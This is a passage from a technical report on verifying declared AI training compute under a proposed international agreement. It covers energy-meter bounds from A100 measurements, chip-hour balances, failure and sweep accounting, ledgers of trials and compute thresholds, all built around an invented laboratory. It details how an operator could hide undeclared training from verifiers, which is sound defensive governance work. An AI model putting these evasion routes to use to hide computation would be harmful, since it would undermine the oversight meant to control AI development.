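Kimpson and colleagues got the remaining numbers from two further experiments. To estimate the overhead, they measured the chip's power in several idle states, from before any program had started to just after heavy work. The readings ranged from 62.9 to 96.2 watts. To allow for meter error, they lowered the bottom of this range by 5 per cent and raised the top by 5 per cent, giving 59.8 to 101.0 watts, a difference of 41.2 watts.

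The energy used by a hidden operation was measured by adding different amounts of extra work to a fixed amount of declared work in a ten-second window. The increase in energy was used to calculate the marginal energy per operation, which excludes power the chip would have drawn anyway. With an allowance for statistical error, this was at least 0.51 picojoules for 8-bit integers and 0.76 picojoules for 16-bit numbers. The extra operations multiplied zeros, which took the least energy of the data tested.

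| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| r_lo to r_hi | Energy per declared 16-bit operation | 1.10 to 2.19 pJ |
| r_cov,lo | Lowest energy per hidden 8-bit operation | 0.51 pJ |
| ΔE₀ | Uncertainty in overhead | 41.2 W multiplied by the running time |
| γ | Peak 8-bit rate ÷ peak 16-bit rate | 2 |

The range for declared work assumes that the verifier has confirmed the 16-bit format by some other method. Without that confirmation, the range would be 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules, and the energy reading would rule out little beyond what the capacity limit already does.

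With the measured values, the two limits are approximately

$$\beta_{\text{energy}} = 2.14h + 0.26 \qquad \beta_{\text{capacity}} = 2(1 - h)$$

| Declared share of capacity, h | Energy limit | Capacity limit | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.47 | 1.80 | 0.47 |
| 0.214 (invented laboratory) | 0.72 | 1.57 | 0.72 |
| 0.42 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 0.70 | 1.75 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The energy limit rises with h and the capacity limit falls, so the smaller of the two is largest where they are equal. Below that point, the chip has spare time but not enough unexplained energy to use it all. Above it, the unexplained energy could power more work than the chip has time left to do. The operator decides how much work to declare, so a guarantee that holds for every declaration must use the worst case, 1.16.

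If the hidden work used 16-bit numbers, the worst case would be 0.66. The capacity limit also assumes published peak rates. Kimpson and colleagues' programs reached 247 trillion 16-bit and 308 trillion 8-bit operations a second. That ratio is only 1.25, which lowers the 8-bit figure to 0.91.

The calculation also assumes that every quantity takes its most favorable value for the operator at the same time, which may not be possible on a real chip. To find out how much hidden work is possible, Kimpson and colleagues compared pairs of runs with the same declared work. The first run used data that took more energy to process. The second used data that took less, and the chip spent the saved energy on undeclared 8-bit work. They counted the hidden work as undetected if the second run's energy was no more than three standard deviations above the first run's average.

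The largest amount of hidden computation that passed the energy check was 0.41 of capacity, at an h of 0.216. This is a lower bound on how much can go undetected by a meter, and the calculation gives an upper bound of 0.72 at the same h. Each hidden operation used 0.54 picojoules, close to the energy used to multiply zeros, so the test shows that undeclared arithmetic can go undetected but not that someone could train a useful model this way. The repeat that used the most energy was only 0.86 per cent below the threshold.

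### What further information would achieve

Kimpson and colleagues then calculated how far β falls if the verifier can confirm more about the declared work or assume more about the hidden work. Each step below keeps all earlier conditions.

| Additional condition | Worst-case β | Can a verifier meet it now? |
|---|---|---|
| Declared work ran in the declared 16-bit format | 1.16 | Needs a check other than a power meter |
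| Verifier knows the clock speed and memory locality | Not calculated | No deployable method |
| Verifier re-executes the declared work | 0.34 | Not usefully, without the clock speed |
| Hidden work resembles the measured transformer blocks | 0.071 | An assumption about the operator, not a check |
| Overhead is that of a chip with a job loaded | 0.059 | Reasonable for a chip in continuous use |

Knowing the clock speed would also reveal the voltage, which follows from it. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that the chip could report its clock speed in a form others can authenticate, the site could lock the clock, or an antenna near the rack could detect it. They consider none of these methods deployable today. They give no value of β for knowing the clock speed, partly because they never measured the effect of voltage.

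If the verifier re-executes the declared work on its own chips, it can measure the energy per operation directly instead of allowing for the whole range from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules. Some uncertainty remains because the two sets of chips are not identical. Kimpson and colleagues assumed a difference of 0.05 picojoules per operation, which reduces β to 0.34. If the difference were 0.2 picojoules, which they suggest is possible between chips from different makers, β would be about 0.54.

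These figures apply only when the verifier knows the clock speed. If the verifier doesn't know it, the operator may have run the chips at a different voltage, and Kimpson and colleagues put β at about 1. Re-execution would then add very little to a check of the number format.

**Transformer blocks.** Multiplying zeros does not train anything, so a verifier might reasonably assume that hidden operations use more than 0.51 picojoules each. Kimpson and colleagues took one layer of Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, converted it to 8-bit integers and ran it on real text. In the only two configurations they tested, each operation used at least 2.53 picojoules and at least 3.16 picojoules, respectively. Using the lower value reduces β from 0.34 to 0.071, by far the largest proportional reduction in the sequence. But they don't claim that all useful computation uses this much energy. An operator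 with a more energy-efficient program could exceed this bound even if the verifier's measurements were correct.

A chip that is working throughout the measured period cannot have overhead as low as that of a chip on which no program has started. Excluding that state reduces the width of the overhead range from 41.2 to 31.3 watts and β to 0.059. About 70 per cent of the remaining uncertainty comes from overhead, and a trusted direct measurement of it would lower β to 0.030.

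The verifier could instead assume that hidden training uses 16-bit numbers. Kimpson and colleagues argue that nobody would train a frontier model in 8-bit integers, and the assumption reduces β from 1.16 to 0.66, or from 0.34 to 0.23 with re-execution. The argument is weaker for newer chips that support 8-bit floating-point numbers, the format used for much of DeepSeek-V3's training. This assumption also can't be combined with the one about transformer blocks, since each gives a different value for the energy used by a hidden operation.

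### The invented laboratory's energy

The laboratory declared 4.8 × 10^23 operations, 21 per cent of what its chips could do in 2 million chip-hours. The A100 measurements give the following range for the energy of an honest run, measured at the chips. These figures are illustrative and assume that every chip at the site behaves like the one A100 tested.

| | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Declared work, at 1.10 or 2.19 pJ per operation | 147 MWh | 292 MWh |
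| Overhead, at 59.8 or 101.0 W per chip | 120 MWh | 202 MWh |
| Total | 266 MWh | 494 MWh |

Suppose the meters recorded 494 megawatt-hours. The declared work could have used all of it. But it could have used only 266 megawatt-hours, leaving 228 megawatt-hours for hidden operations. At 0.51 picojoules each, that is enough for 1.6 × 10^24 hidden operations, more than three times as many as in the declared run.

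A lower reading would rule out more hidden computation. At 350 megawatt-hours, at most 84 megawatt-hours could have gone to hidden work, enough for 5.9 × 10^23 operations. The reading itself is therefore useful to the verifier, since β describes only the highest, and so least informative, reading consistent with an honest declaration.

Further conditions reduce the maximum as follows, all at the laboratory's own h of 0.214.

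| What the verifier knows or assumes | Hidden operations still possible |
|---|---|
| Declared format confirmed | 1.6 × 10^24 |
| The same, with hidden work in 16-bit format | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| Declared work re-executed at a known clock speed | 6.3 × 10^23 |
| Hidden work also limited to the measured transformer blocks | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| Overhead also limited to that of a chip with a job loaded | 1.0 × 10^23 |

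Even in the strictest case, the remainder is about ten times the MIRI draft's lower threshold, but only a tenth of the level at which the draft would ban a run. Most of the remainder comes from overhead, which varies by tens of watts per chip over 2 million hours, so more precise information about the declared model would hardly reduce it.

The maximum also rises if the laboratory claims recomputation. Repeating the whole forward pass would bring the declared work to 6.4 × 10^23 executed operations, and the extra uncertainty about their energy use would raise the first figure in the table from 1.6 × 10^24 to 1.9 × 10^24.

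### Comparison with chip-hours

At 40 per cent utilization, the chip-hours allowed 4.2 × 10^23 hidden operations, about a quarter of what the energy reading allows. The chip-hour figure counts only the training operations that could be run in the spare time, in 16-bit format and at a realistic speed, while the energy figure includes any operation the chip can execute, even an 8-bit multiplication of zeros.

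It is fairer to compare the limits set by chip time and by energy under the same pessimistic assumptions. If the chips ran at their peak rate without interruption, the time left over from the declared work would be enough for 3.5 × 10^24 hidden 8-bit operations. The energy reading lowers this limit to 1.6 × 10^24. For 16-bit operations, it lowers the limit from 1.8 × 10^24 to 1.1 × 10^24. These reductions are not enough to rule out a run larger than the declared one.

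If each hidden operation uses as much energy as one in the less energy-intensive transformer block, the unexplained 228 megawatt-hours would power only 3.2 × 10^23 operations, even without re-execution. This figure is closer to the chip-hour estimate, but it depends on the same untested assumption about what the operator would run.

The honest range may also be too low for real training. Its upper end assumes at most 2.19 picojoules per operation, the highest figure from the 16-bit matrix tests. The transformer blocks used more energy per operation than that, even though they did most of their work in 8-bit integers, because a model also uses energy for memory traffic and for operations other than large matrix multiplications. If the protein model needed 3 picojoules per operation, an honest run would use between 520 and 602 megawatt-hours, and a verifier who relied on the table would wrongly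 accuse the laboratory.

Raising the upper end to 3.2 picojoules would avoid that mistake but increase the possible hidden work to 2.6 × 10^24 operations. The lower end of 1.10 comes from multiplying zeros, which no real protein model trains on, so measurements of 16-bit training might move the whole range upward instead of just widening it. The verifier would need those measurements before using these limits in a real inspection.

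### From one chip to a data centre

All the measurements come from one chip model, the A100. Even for that chip, 1.16 is not a firm maximum, because the chip stayed near its top clock speed during the tests. An operator who could use other settings would have a wider range of energy use per operation, and its hidden operations might use less than 0.51 picojoules each.

Chips of the same model also vary. Kimpson and colleagues' check on further A100s covered only three chips. Sinha, Guliani and colleagues (2022), in *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal*, tested more than 90 per cent of the graphics chips in five large clusters. Performance varied by 8 per cent on average within a cluster, with some chips taking one and a half times as long as the typical one. In a cluster of 416 V100s, some drew around 250 watts on a job for which others drew about 300. A verifier that calibrated on a few unusual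 chips could easily be wrong by more than the 0.05 picojoules allowed for re-execution, so it should test a larger sample.

The energy readings came from a counter on the chip, although the method is meant for a separate meter that the operator cannot alter. NVIDIA does not state how accurate this counter is on the A100. The 5 per cent allowance comes from NVIDIA's documentation for much older chips. Nobody has documented whether the counter has the sampling gaps that Yang and colleagues found in the A100's power sensor.

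An external meter would solve the trust problem, but it would also record power that the counter omits. In Kocher and colleagues' H100 server, that power rose by about 40 watts per chip between idling and a stress test. If the hypothetical laboratory's servers varied as much and the verifier could not measure that power separately, the overhead range would almost double. The extra uncertainty would be enough to hide another 5.6 × 10^23 operations, more than the declared run used.

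Kimpson and colleagues do not give a version of the bound for a whole data centre. Chips in a facility share power supplies and cooling, and the operator decides how to divide the declared work among the chips and which formats they use. Each chip has its own h and its own capacity limit, so how much hidden work fits depends on how the declared work is divided, which a single meter for the building would not show.

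## Failed runs, restarts and hyperparameter sweeps

The laboratory's meters recorded 2 million chip-hours, and at 40 per cent utilization the protein model accounts for about 1.07 million of them. Some of the other 0.93 million probably went on crashes and trial runs. Suppose the operator lists 60,000 chip-hours of restarts and 400,000 of sweeps, counting its other trials as sweeps too. These figures are illustrative. The balance becomes

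$$2{,}000{,}000 - 1{,}068{,}000 - 60{,}000 - 400{,}000 = 472{,}000$$

At the same utilization, the unexplained hours could have supplied 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP, half as much as before the deduction. But the operator wrote the list, so any of the hours reported on it could be false.

### Crashes and lost work

The chips in a large training run work in step, so one broken chip usually stops the whole job. To limit how much work is lost, the training program regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's parameters and everything else it needs to continue. After a crash, engineers replace the faulty machine and restart from the last checkpoint, and the chips repeat the work done since it was saved. The time lost is, on average, half the interval between checkpoints plus the time needed to find the fault and restart. *Unicron* (2024), which describes a system that automates recovery, adds that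 the job may also run more slowly afterwards.

The share of chip time lost is roughly

$$\frac{n \times L}{M}$$

where n is the number of chips, L is the number of hours lost per failure and M is the number of chip-hours between failures. The share grows with n because each failure stops every chip.

Several developers have disclosed enough to calculate M. Meta released its training records for OPT-175B, a 2022 language model. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, counts more than 40 interruptions in two weeks of these records and also gives a rate for BLOOM. *TrainMover* (2024) cites Meta's figure for a typical job on 1,024 chips, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) classifies every interruption in a 54-day period.

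| Run | Reported failures | Chip-hours per failure | Failures expected in 2 million chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B, 992 A100s | More than 40 in two weeks | 8,300 | 240 |
| BLOOM, 384 chips | 1 to 2 a week | 32,000–65,000 | 31–62 |
| Typical group of 128 chips (*Unicron*) | 1 to 7 a week | 3,100–21,500 | 93–650 |
| Meta job on 1,024 chips | One every 7.9 hours | 8,100 | 250 |
| Llama 3, 16,384 H100s | 419 in 54 days | 51,000 | 39 |

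The Llama 3 run had 466 interruptions, of which 47 were planned. Meta attributed about 78 per cent of the unexpected ones to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Even so, the chips spent more than 90 per cent of the elapsed time on useful training. The lost time was therefore at most 130 hours, or an average of 17 minutes per interruption. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that the failures lowered the run's utilization by only 1 per cent.

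They also expect a cluster of 100,000 chips to have a hardware failure about every 30 minutes, which is nearly the same rate per chip as Llama 3's. If each failure stopped work for 17 minutes, the cluster would lose more than half its time, so the largest sites need much faster recovery. A cluster of 2,000 chips with the same delay per failure would lose about 1 per cent of its time.

*The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that ByteDance reached 97 per cent effective training time over three months on 9,600 chips. It also reports about 44,000 failures in the same period. The remaining 3 per cent of the time would allow only five seconds per failure, so the count probably covers many other jobs as well.

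Losses can be far higher when recovery is slow. In one case from the survey, failures wasted 56 per cent of total training time. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) describes a developer that at first restarted every failed job by hand and lost a lot of progress. A month later, the developer lost much less while training a 123-billion-parameter model, because it saved checkpoints more often and had the program save its work before a planned stop.

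The invented laboratory claims to have lost 60,000 chip-hours to failures, or 3 per cent of the total. At Llama 3's failure rate it would have had about 40 failures, each losing 1,500 chip-hours, or 45 minutes on 2,000 chips. That is the average loss with a checkpoint every 90 minutes, so the claim is believable. At OPT-175B's failure rate, the same loss per failure would come to 360,000 chip-hours. An honest laboratory might lose that much if its machines were new. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes language models trained on a cluster that had not yet entered regular service and was therefore expected to have more faulty chips.

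The verifier can check the claimed number of restarts against its own power meters. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) reports that H100s drew more than 600 watts each while a model trained and just over 100 watts whenever the program saved a checkpoint. A crash that stops the whole job should produce a similar drop, usually a longer one. If an operator claims forty restarts but the meters show fewer than forty such drops, the operator would need to explain the difference. An operator could fake the drops by pausing its chips, but it would also need training logs in which the step count jumps back each time.

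### Rollbacks and idle chips

Training can fail even when the hardware works. The loss, which measures the model's prediction error, may suddenly jump, or the calculations may overflow. Engineers then go back to a checkpoint from before the trouble began and try again, perhaps with different settings. They may not notice the problem at once, so a rollback can discard far more work than a crash. Going back one day on 2,000 chips discards 48,000 chip-hours, and going back a week discards 336,000.

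A dishonest operator would therefore be able to explain away more compute with one invented rollback than with dozens of invented crashes. A claimed rollback is fairly easy to check, though, because a real one leaves a record of the rising loss and usually some checkpoints from the abandoned part of the run. ByteDance's monitoring system checks for a fivefold jump in the loss or in the size of the parameter updates, and an operator with a similar system would also have a record of its alerts.

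Keeping spare machines is another legitimate use of chips. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes training a 65-billion-parameter language model on 60 servers, with four more in reserve because hardware problems occurred almost every week. The spares were 6 per cent of the chips, and they would add to the measured compute only if the verifier counted reserved hours instead of active ones.

Time spent waiting is harder to classify. When Morrison and colleagues trained the Olmo 3 models by reinforcement learning, the chips that updated the model spent about 75 per cent of their time waiting for other chips to generate answers, and drew 130 to 220 watts on average, somewhat more than an idle H100. An agreement would have to specify whether a waiting chip counts as active.

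The verifier also has to avoid deducting interruptions twice. If it takes its utilization figure from whole runs, as with the Apertus average of about 30 per cent, the figure already accounts for the lost time. The 40 per cent in the example is closer to the utilization of a run without interruptions, so the verifier can fairly deduct restarts separately.

### Experiments before the final run

Before training a large model, a laboratory has to choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. The number of trials in a hyperparameter sweep grows quickly as settings are added. Testing every combination of five learning rates, four batch sizes and three model shapes takes 60 trials. Scaling experiments train models of increasing size to predict how well a much larger one will perform. Ablations remove one component or data source at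 a time to see whether it helped. Some projects also train a large model for weeks and then abandon it.

Evaluation usually takes much less compute than training because it needs only forward passes. Testing the 20-billion-parameter protein model at 100 checkpoints, on a billion tokens each time, would take 4 × 10^21 FLOP, less than 1 per cent of the declared run.

Developers rarely publish how much compute or energy their experiments use, but the Allen Institute for AI has done so twice for its open language models. In the 2025 study, Morrison and colleagues counted 813 development runs for models of up to 13 billion parameters. These runs took 680,000 chip-hours, an average of about 840 each. They used 459 megawatt-hours and the final runs used 913, so development accounted for about a third of the combined energy.

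Even this figure depends on which runs count as final. The 913 megawatt-hours include six models that the institute trained for internal experiments and never released. Counting them as development instead would raise development energy from 50 to 66 per cent of the energy used for final runs.

Development took a much larger share in the 2026 study of Olmo 3, which covers models of 7 and 32 billion parameters:

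| Stage | Final runs (chip-hours) | Development (chip-hours) | Development share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1.28 million | 2.79 million | 68.5% |
| Midtraining and data mixing | 62,000 | 2.42 million | 97.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 21,000 | 278,000 | 92.9% |
| Preference tuning | 1,900 | 65,000 | 97.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 115,000 | 1.30 million | 91.8% |
| Total | 1.49 million | 6.85 million | 82.2% |

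The experiments took 4.6 times as many chip-hours as the final runs, and 39 times as many for midtraining. Morrison and colleagues attribute the increase since the earlier models to the additional stages, each of which needs its own experiments. They compare the 82 per cent with an earlier share of about 50 per cent, but in the 2025 study that figure was the ratio of development to final training, so development's share of the total grew by more than they suggest.

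Commercial developers seem to divide their computing in a similar way. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the share of three companies' research computing budgets that went to the final training of released models. It was 9.6 per cent at OpenAI in 2024, 22.6 per cent at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai. MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. At these three companies, the rest of the research computing therefore cost between 3.4 and 9.4 times as much as the final runs.

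These estimates are rough. Epoch AI based OpenAI's $5 billion research budget on press reports of investor documents from September 2024, which included a projection for the last quarter. For MiniMax, about 40 per cent of the estimated training cost comes from one video model, which could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Inferring arithmetic from spending also overstates how much was done in experiments because, as Denain and Wu point out, chips are idle for more of the time during research than in a final run. A company's budget also pays for basic research and synthetic data, as well as work on a particular model.

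Serving users is another legitimate use of computing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that it took about half of OpenAI's computing in 2025. If the invented laboratory let outside scientists run its protein model on the same chips, the balance would need a term for that use.

Developers of scientific models seem not to publish comparable figures. A protein model trained in one stage has no preference tuning or reinforcement learning, so Olmo 3's overall ratio is probably too high for it. The 2025 study and Olmo 3's pretraining are better guides. Development used half as much energy as the final runs in the 2025 study, and 2.2 times as many chip-hours in Olmo 3's pretraining. For a final run of 1.07 million chip-hours, these ratios give a range of about 530,000 to 2.3 million chip-hours of development. The upper figure is more than the site's meters recorded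 in total.

By that standard, the laboratory's 400,000 chip-hours are modest. But it could have listed every remaining hour as a sweep, about 870,000 in all, and still been within the range that honest developers report. An operator can attribute a few per cent of a site's computing to crashes and restarts without much challenge, but can attribute nearly all of it to experiments, so one with computing to hide would report it as experiments.

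### A ledger of trials

The verifier cannot test a single line that declares 400,000 hours of sweeps. Baker and colleagues want to check that declared uses are reproducible and that they add up to the measured total, which requires a separate entry for each trial. Each entry would give the parameter and token counts, the settings, the chips used, the start and end times and the chip-hours. The verifier can then calculate the work in each trial as it does for the final run.

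The invented laboratory's ledger might look like this in summary:

| Trials | Model and data, each | Total work (FLOP) | Hours listed | Hours needed at 40% utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 runs to choose the learning rate and batch size | 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 1.4 × 10^22 | 45,000 | 32,000 |
| 20 scaling experiments | 3 billion parameters, 60 billion tokens | 2.2 × 10^22 | 60,000 | 48,000 |
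| 15 data ablations | 7 billion parameters, 50 billion tokens | 3.2 × 10^22 | 85,000 | 70,000 |
| 1 abandoned model | 20 billion parameters, 400 billion tokens | 4.8 × 10^22 | 130,000 | 107,000 |
| Short tests and crashed trials | Not recorded | – | 80,000 | – |
| Total | | 1.2 × 10^23 | 400,000 | 257,000 |

At 40 per cent utilization, the declared models and data account for only 257,000 of the 400,000 chip-hours. Small models use chips less efficiently and short jobs spend more of their time starting up, which could plausibly explain some of the difference. But the remaining 143,000 chip-hours could have supplied 6.4 × 10^22 FLOP, six times the lower threshold in the MIRI draft. The entry for short tests is the weakest because it lists hours without any declared computation to compare them with. A verifier could limit such entries to a small total and require a full record for any trial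 above, say, 100 chip-hours.

The ledger also shows which experiments need their own approval. The abandoned model still falls between the draft's two thresholds, because training it took 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP. The 15 data ablations are each below the lower threshold but exceed it together, and large searches count as training runs under the draft.

Erben and colleagues recommend leaving discarded experimental branches out of a model's compute total under the EU AI Act, because they add to general knowledge rather than directly to the model's parameters. The balance of chip-hours still has to include these branches, as with synthetic data.

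Labels can also change. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model went through one fine-tuning stage twice, at two learning rates, and the team then merged the results. Each run took about 9,000 chip-hours. In many projects one of them would have been a discarded trial, but here both became part of the final model. The ledger should let the operator reclassify an entry, but it should record when the operator did so and count the hours only once.

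An operator that writes its ledger after the run can see how many chip-hours are unexplained and invent enough trials to account for them. Declaring each sweep before it starts prevents this. The declaration would give the range of settings, the largest model, the number of trials and a maximum number of chip-hours. Erben and colleagues place the scaling experiments two to six weeks before the main run, and they expect a developer to have ablation results and an estimate of hardware failure rates by the time it commits its chips. Much of the information is therefore available before the main run starts. Advance declaration does little against an operator that planned its hidden run from the start and declared an oversized sweep to cover it.

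**Logs and checkpoints.** A completed trial should leave a loss curve and a trained model. The models need very little storage. In 16-bit format, the final parameters of the 155 smaller trials in the table would take up about 570 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk. *LLM360 K2* reports saving 360 checkpoints of a single run, and saving that many for the protein model would take about 14 terabytes for the parameters alone. With these records, the verifier can pick entries at random and re-run part of each.

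Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators accept averages for very large sites instead of a log for each chip, because constant failures would make individual logs unwieldy. But averages would hide many of the restarts and trials that a verifier needs to examine. Full logs should be manageable at a site with 2,000 chips and perhaps 40 to 240 failures.

An operator could list 120 small trials in the ledger and use those hours to train a large language model in pieces, resuming from checkpoints as an honest operator would after a crash. The verifier should therefore compare the listed number of chips and the start and end times with the meter readings.

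### A cap on the allowance

An agreement could also limit development to a fixed fraction of the final run. With equal utilization, a cap of 50 per cent means that false trials can hide at most half as much computation as the declared run:

| Cap | Development hours allowed | Most that false entries could hide |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 21,000 | 9.6 × 10^21 FLOP |
| 10% | 107,000 | 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP |
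| 50% | 534,000 | 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 100% | 1.07 million | 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP |

In the last row, the limit is the number of metered hours remaining rather than the cap. The laboratory's 460,000 hours of restarts and sweeps would fall within a 50 per cent cap but exceed a 10 per cent one.

Only the 2 per cent cap keeps the hidden amount below the MIRI draft's lower threshold. Judging by the Allen Institute's figures, no laboratory could develop a large model under that cap. A cap that laboratories could work under would therefore limit the size of a hidden run, but it couldn't rule out every run that would need approval.

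A cap based on the final run gives the operator another reason to exaggerate that run. Declaring four epochs instead of two doubles both the declared work and the development allowance. The verifier could avoid this by fixing the allowance in hours when it approves the project, based on the planned model, and not raising it just because the final run grew. Counting restarts separately would also help, so that crashes caused by bad hardware don't reduce the number of experiments a laboratory can run.

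The cap is hard to set. Denain and Wu considered whether companies that trail the leaders need fewer experiments because they can copy what has already worked. They drew no firm conclusion, because MiniMax's figures fit this idea and Z.ai's don't. An exempt laboratory that reuses a published protein design might need little development, while one with a new design could need several times as much compute for development as for its final run. A single percentage for both would be too generous to the first or too strict for the second.

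### The cost to honest scientists

The result of one experiment often determines the next. The laboratory may plan 15 data ablations and find after the third that the dataset contains thousands of mislabelled proteins. It then needs new trials that it could not have declared a month earlier. If the verifier takes two weeks to approve them, 2,000 chips can lose 672,000 chip-hours of possible work, which is more than the total for all the listed restarts and sweeps.

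The rule can allow for this by requiring notice instead of permission. The operator would add each trial to the ledger before starting it, and the verifier would object only if the trial exceeded a size limit or the total approached the cap. A reserve of perhaps 5 per cent of the final run could cover tests that are too short to announce. In the example, even that reserve is 53,000 chip-hours, enough for 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP of hidden work, which is above the lower threshold.

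Most of the record-keeping could be automatic, since the software that schedules jobs already records when each one started and how many chips it used. A person would still have to explain what each run was for, which is tedious but possible for a project with 813 development runs. The burden may grow, because Morrison and colleagues expect that systems that use language models to improve training recipes will increase experimentation.

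The loss of secrecy may be a bigger objection to a complete ledger of runs than the paperwork. The ledger shows which ideas a laboratory tried and which failed, and a competitor could use it to avoid the same mistakes. Scientists might respond by running their most original experiments on machines the verifier doesn't monitor, or by not running them at all.

Strict rules would also hurt weaker laboratories most. An experienced team can reuse settings from its last model, recover from a crash in minutes and stay well below the cap. A university group with a new cluster and no automatic recovery will have more failed trials and worse records, so it may look more suspicious, even when it reports honestly, than a laboratory that cheats carefully.

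## How large a gap matters and when to raise an alarm

After the verifier subtracts the final run, the restarts and the sweeps, 472,000 of the invented laboratory's chip-hours remain unexplained. The verifier has to judge whether that is enough computing to matter, and whether the gap is real or comes from errors in its own estimates.

### What the unexplained hours could train

At 40 per cent utilization, the hours amount to 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP. What an operator could train with this depends on how it divides the compute between parameters and data. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that a fixed amount of compute gives the best language model at about 20 tokens per parameter. With D = 20N, the usual formula becomes

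$$C = 6N \times 20N = 120N^2$$

and therefore

$$N = \sqrt{\frac{2.1 \times 10^{23}}{120}} \approx 4.2 \times 10^{10}$$

The laboratory could have trained a language model with 42 billion parameters, about twice the size of its declared protein model, on 840 billion tokens. Errors in the compute figure change this model size fairly slowly because it grows with the square root of compute, so doubling the compute gives 59 billion parameters instead of 84 billion. An operator might also prefer a smaller model that costs less to run, and could use the original compute to train one with 8 billion parameters on 4.4 trillion tokens.

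The table compares the gap with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The Olmo figures are estimated from base-training chip-hours at 29 per cent utilization, and the others come from the 6ND rule.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 2.6 × 10^23 | 1.2 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 1.2 × 10^24 | 5.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 16 |
| Apertus 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | 30 |
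| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 180 |

A hidden language model trained from scratch in these hours would probably be worse than several models the operator could download for free. The operator would gain more by using the hours to improve one of those models, or by adding them to hours hidden elsewhere.

### Thresholds in law and in proposals

Governments have mostly set their compute thresholds far above this gap. Erben and colleagues would raise the EU AI Act's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP because they think the current one covers too many older models. The United States used 10^26 in Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed in 2023 and Trump revoked in 2025.

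| Threshold | FLOP | Gap as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, monitoring and approval | 10^22 | 21 times |
| MIRI draft, ban | 10^24 | 21% |
| EU AI Act, extra duties | 10^25 | 2% |
| Erben and colleagues' proposal | 10^26 | 0.2% |
| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^26 | 0.2% |

The American order also made companies report any computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second. A hall with 2,000 A100s peaks at 6 × 10^17, less than 1 per cent of that threshold.

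The limits differ so much because they have different purposes. Erben and colleagues want the European threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which is about as many as a regulator can examine properly. Developers' largest training runs have grown four- to fivefold a year, so a threshold with that purpose has to rise. The purpose of an agreement to halt AI development would be to keep everyone below a fixed level of capability. Better training methods let developers reach that level with less compute, so its threshold has to fall.

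For the invented laboratory, whether the gap matters depends largely on the threshold chosen. The gap could contain 21 runs that each needed approval under the lower MIRI threshold, but it is about a fifth the size of the smallest run the ban forbids.

### Starting from an existing model

Pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, usually takes most of the compute. An operator who starts from a downloaded model skips this step and needs compute only for the changes. The unexplained hours could supply about 400 times the compute for the preference tuning of a 405-billion-parameter model described earlier.

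Distillation, or training on a teacher model's output, takes similarly little compute. Suppose a teacher with 37 billion active parameters, as in DeepSeek-V3, writes 10 billion tokens of worked answers, and the operator tunes a 32-billion-parameter open model on them once. Writing the answers takes 7 × 10^20 FLOP and the tuning 1.9 × 10^21. The total is about 1 per cent of the gap and well below even the lower MIRI threshold.

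Reinforcement learning can take much more compute. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek-R1's developers used about 20 per cent of its compute for post-training, mainly to improve its reasoning. If the whole model took 4 × 10^24 FLOP, as MIRI's researchers estimate, post-training took about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly four times the gap. An operator could not repeat that in 472,000 hours, but it could do something similar to a smaller model.

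If post-training continues to get more effective, limits on total compute could lose much of their value. Developers would stop training new base models and keep improving old ones with little extra compute, which Erben and colleagues describe as one of two ways compute thresholds might fail. They saw no sign of this in 2025, when training runs were still growing, but a ban on large runs would give developers a strong reason to do it.

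Seferis and Fist (2026) argue in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that if dangerous capabilities need, for example, 100 times the compute of today's open models, starting from one of those models saves only about 1 per cent of the work. This is only partly reassuring, because it depends on how far open models are from being dangerous, and the paper's examples are mostly from 2024. Once an open model is close to the dangerous level, the same reasoning implies that a small amount of hidden compute could be enough to reach it.

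### How fast the important amount shrinks

Better algorithms, data and training recipes reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Seferis and Fist use a rate of about threefold a year, so a model that needs 10^24 FLOP today might need a third of that next year. The figure goes back to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which found that the compute needed halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That range corresponds to a yearly improvement of between 1.8 and 5.3 times.

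At the central rate, 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP, the amount the laboratory used, would achieve 17 months from now what 10^24 FLOP achieves today. This would take about two years and seven months at the slowest rate in the interval, and about 11 months at the fastest. An agreement that kept its ban at 10^24 FLOP would therefore gradually permit the kind of model it was written to prevent.

The range is wide because the evidence is indirect. Erben and colleagues point out that testing the efficiency of new methods at the largest scale is too expensive for almost anyone, and that breakthroughs tend to come suddenly. A halt might also slow the trend, since researchers would have fewer large runs to try new ideas on. An agreement would do better to review its thresholds regularly than to set a fixed rate of decline.

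### The gap as a measurement

The 472,000 hours are an estimate, and the verifier can calculate how uncertain it is.

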